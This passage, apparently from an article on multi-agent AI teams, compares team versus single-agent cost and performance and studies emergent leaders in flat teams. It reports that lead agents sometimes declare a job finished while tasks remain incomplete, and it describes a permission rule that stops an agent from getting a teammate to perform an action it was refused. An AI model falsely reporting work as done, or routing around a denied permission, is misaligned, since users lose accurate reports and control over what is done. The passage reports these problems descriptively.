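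The software also limits the authority of the lead's messages. It tells each recipient that a message came from another Claude session, not the user. No agent can give consent on the user's behalf, and an agent denied permission for an action can't get around this by asking a teammate to do it. These rules should reduce the damage from a mistaken lead, at least for actions that need the user's permission. Labeling messages this way might also make teammates less deferential, but Anthropic gives no data on this.

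According to the manual's list of common problems, the lead may start doing the work itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or decide that the team has finished when some tasks are incomplete. The manual suggests that the user tell the lead to wait or keep going, so in practice the lead is corrected mainly by a person. Teammates also make mistakes, such as forgetting to mark a task as completed, which holds up everyone who depends on it. Users can message any teammate directly, or add a software check that stops agents from marking a task as complete too early.

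### Whether built-in teams are worth their cost

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) is a more independent test of such products, by a company that evaluates models. It had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, each model working both alone and as the lead of a team. A lead could have up to five subagents at once. Its instructions were to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then combine and check the results. The score is the average percentage of an application's tests that passed:

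| Model and reasoning effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost per app, alone | Cost per app, team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

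Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the gain of 7.3 points for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort is statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), and it would remain significant after allowing for the four comparisons. The single agent did worst in this setting, which left more room for improvement. The results for Opus at maximum effort are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

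An alternative to using a team is to have a single agent reason more. For GPT 6 Sol, moving from medium to maximum effort added 11.4 points for $3.60 per application, or about 32 cents a point. Adding a team at medium effort cost about 25 cents a point and was much faster, but the team scored lower than the single agent at maximum effort.

The two models led very differently. GPT 6 Sol divided the application among subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers one group after another. At maximum effort, the speed-up was about 1.4 for teams led by GPT 6 Sol and only about 0.43 for those led by Opus.

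Most of the extra cost came from subagents rereading their own histories, not from the lead. With Opus at maximum effort, the subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 17 million for the lead and 55 million for a single agent. Each of the eight set-ups built every application only once. The test had no flat teams, so it shows whether a led team is worth paying for on this kind of job but can't show whether the lead improves the team.

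### When to do without subagents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends using several agents when irrelevant material would fill up one agent's history, when parts of the work can proceed in parallel, or when the parts need different tools or instructions. In other situations, the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefits. Anthropic sells the models that these teams run on, so its advice to use fewer agents goes against its immediate interest and deserves some weight.

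In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work, and they often took longer. One team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company also describes customers who spent months building elaborate teams and then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. It recommends giving an agent a whole feature, including the tests, because each handover loses information.

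Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that developers should retest their designs whenever models improve and remove whatever no longer helps. It doesn't single out subagents for removal, but it gives a reason to retest them. With Opus 4.6, subagents improved BrowseComp results by only 2.8 per cent over the best single-agent runs. The 90 per cent gain in 2025 came from a different test, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but stronger models may well benefit less from a team.

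A team can also save money if its subagents run on a cheaper model. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, a team with Claude Fable 5 leading Sonnet 5 subagents reached 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46 per cent of the cost. On an easier set of questions with far less to read, the same arrangement cost 60 per cent more and brought no benefit, according to claudefa.st, which attributes the result to Anthropic's Lance Martin.

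Anthropic also tried the reverse, with Sonnet 5 doing the work and asking Fable 5 for advice about once per task. On a set of coding problems, this reached about 92 per cent of Fable 5's performance at 63 per cent of the cost, so a stronger model can help a team without being in charge of it. The two arrangements were tested on different tasks, so the figures don't show which is better.

### Leaders that nobody appointed

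Leaders rarely emerged in the flat teams of *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. One agent gave most of the instructions from start to finish in only five runs. All five involved small teams working on the same problem, finding the source of groundwater pollution from measurements in wells. An answer consists of nine numbers, such as the source's position and size. Each agent can submit one answer every two minutes and gets a score back, and the team's result is its members' best score.

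The researchers read one of the five runs in full. Its five agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours. After about an hour and 25 minutes, Agent 4 found a promising region. Eight minutes later, Agent 2 thanked Agent 4 and took the lead, dividing up the next experiments and telling Agent 1 to change its planned settings.

Agent 2 then declared some directions closed to everyone. When two teammates disagreed about one of these directions, it announced which result would prove which teammate right, then ran a single test. Later it set up a queue, with a named agent responsible for each step. The submission records show that teammates took the steps they were given.

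At least one teammate, Agent 1, had a competing theory that the best value of one setting would shift during the search, while Agent 2 kept it fixed. Agent 1 withdrew its theory when a score contradicted it, and wrote that Agent 2 had been right. Scores are a much better reason to follow a leader than a title is, but relying on them requires a judge that scores every answer within minutes.

Agent 2's leadership also reduced Agent 4's output. After two agents had submitted the same answer, Agent 2 told Agent 4 to hold back while Agent 2 continued the search alone. Agent 4 agreed and spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. Its rate of submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes, or about 13 fewer submissions in total. Agent 2 then took over the step that Agent 4 had been waiting to try, and Agent 4 agreed to that as well.

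The team's best score was 60.3 when Agent 2 took charge and 67.9 when it posted its last instructions about five hours later. The score reached 73.05 by the end of the run, after about five more hours without a leader. The team improved by about 1.5 points an hour under Agent 2 and 1.0 afterwards, but progress usually slows as a score approaches its limit, so this difference is weak evidence about the leader's value. The run finished fourth among ten five-agent runs, so having a leader did not clearly help the team or badly hurt it.

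Most teams on this problem coordinated without a leader. In 86 per cent of them, agents started announcing which answer they would try next so that teammates wouldn't waste a turn on it. These announcements were not very reliable. In two runs that the researchers could check, 43 per cent of them reserved an untried answer that the agent then submitted within two minutes, but a third named an answer that a teammate had tried minutes before. On this problem and one other, the agent with the best score received 17.5 per cent of its teammates' agreement and the same share of their rejections, so agents were not simply deferring to whoever was ahead.

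The researchers also appointed a manager in separate teams of ten agents. On all three tasks with reported results, the managed teams did worse than both flat teams and the same number of agents working independently. On the groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. The researchers blame delays, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

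This was a particularly restrictive kind of leadership. Workers could send the manager questions, but they were prompted not to choose their own experiments, even when idle. The manager's answers didn't count, so a managed team also had one fewer agent competing for the best score. By contrast, Agent 2's teammates could read everyone's discoveries on the forum and were free to ignore Agent 2's instructions. Cursor's workers can't talk to one another either, but they can start a new task without waiting for a planner to respond to their last one. That may be why planners helped there and the manager did harm here.
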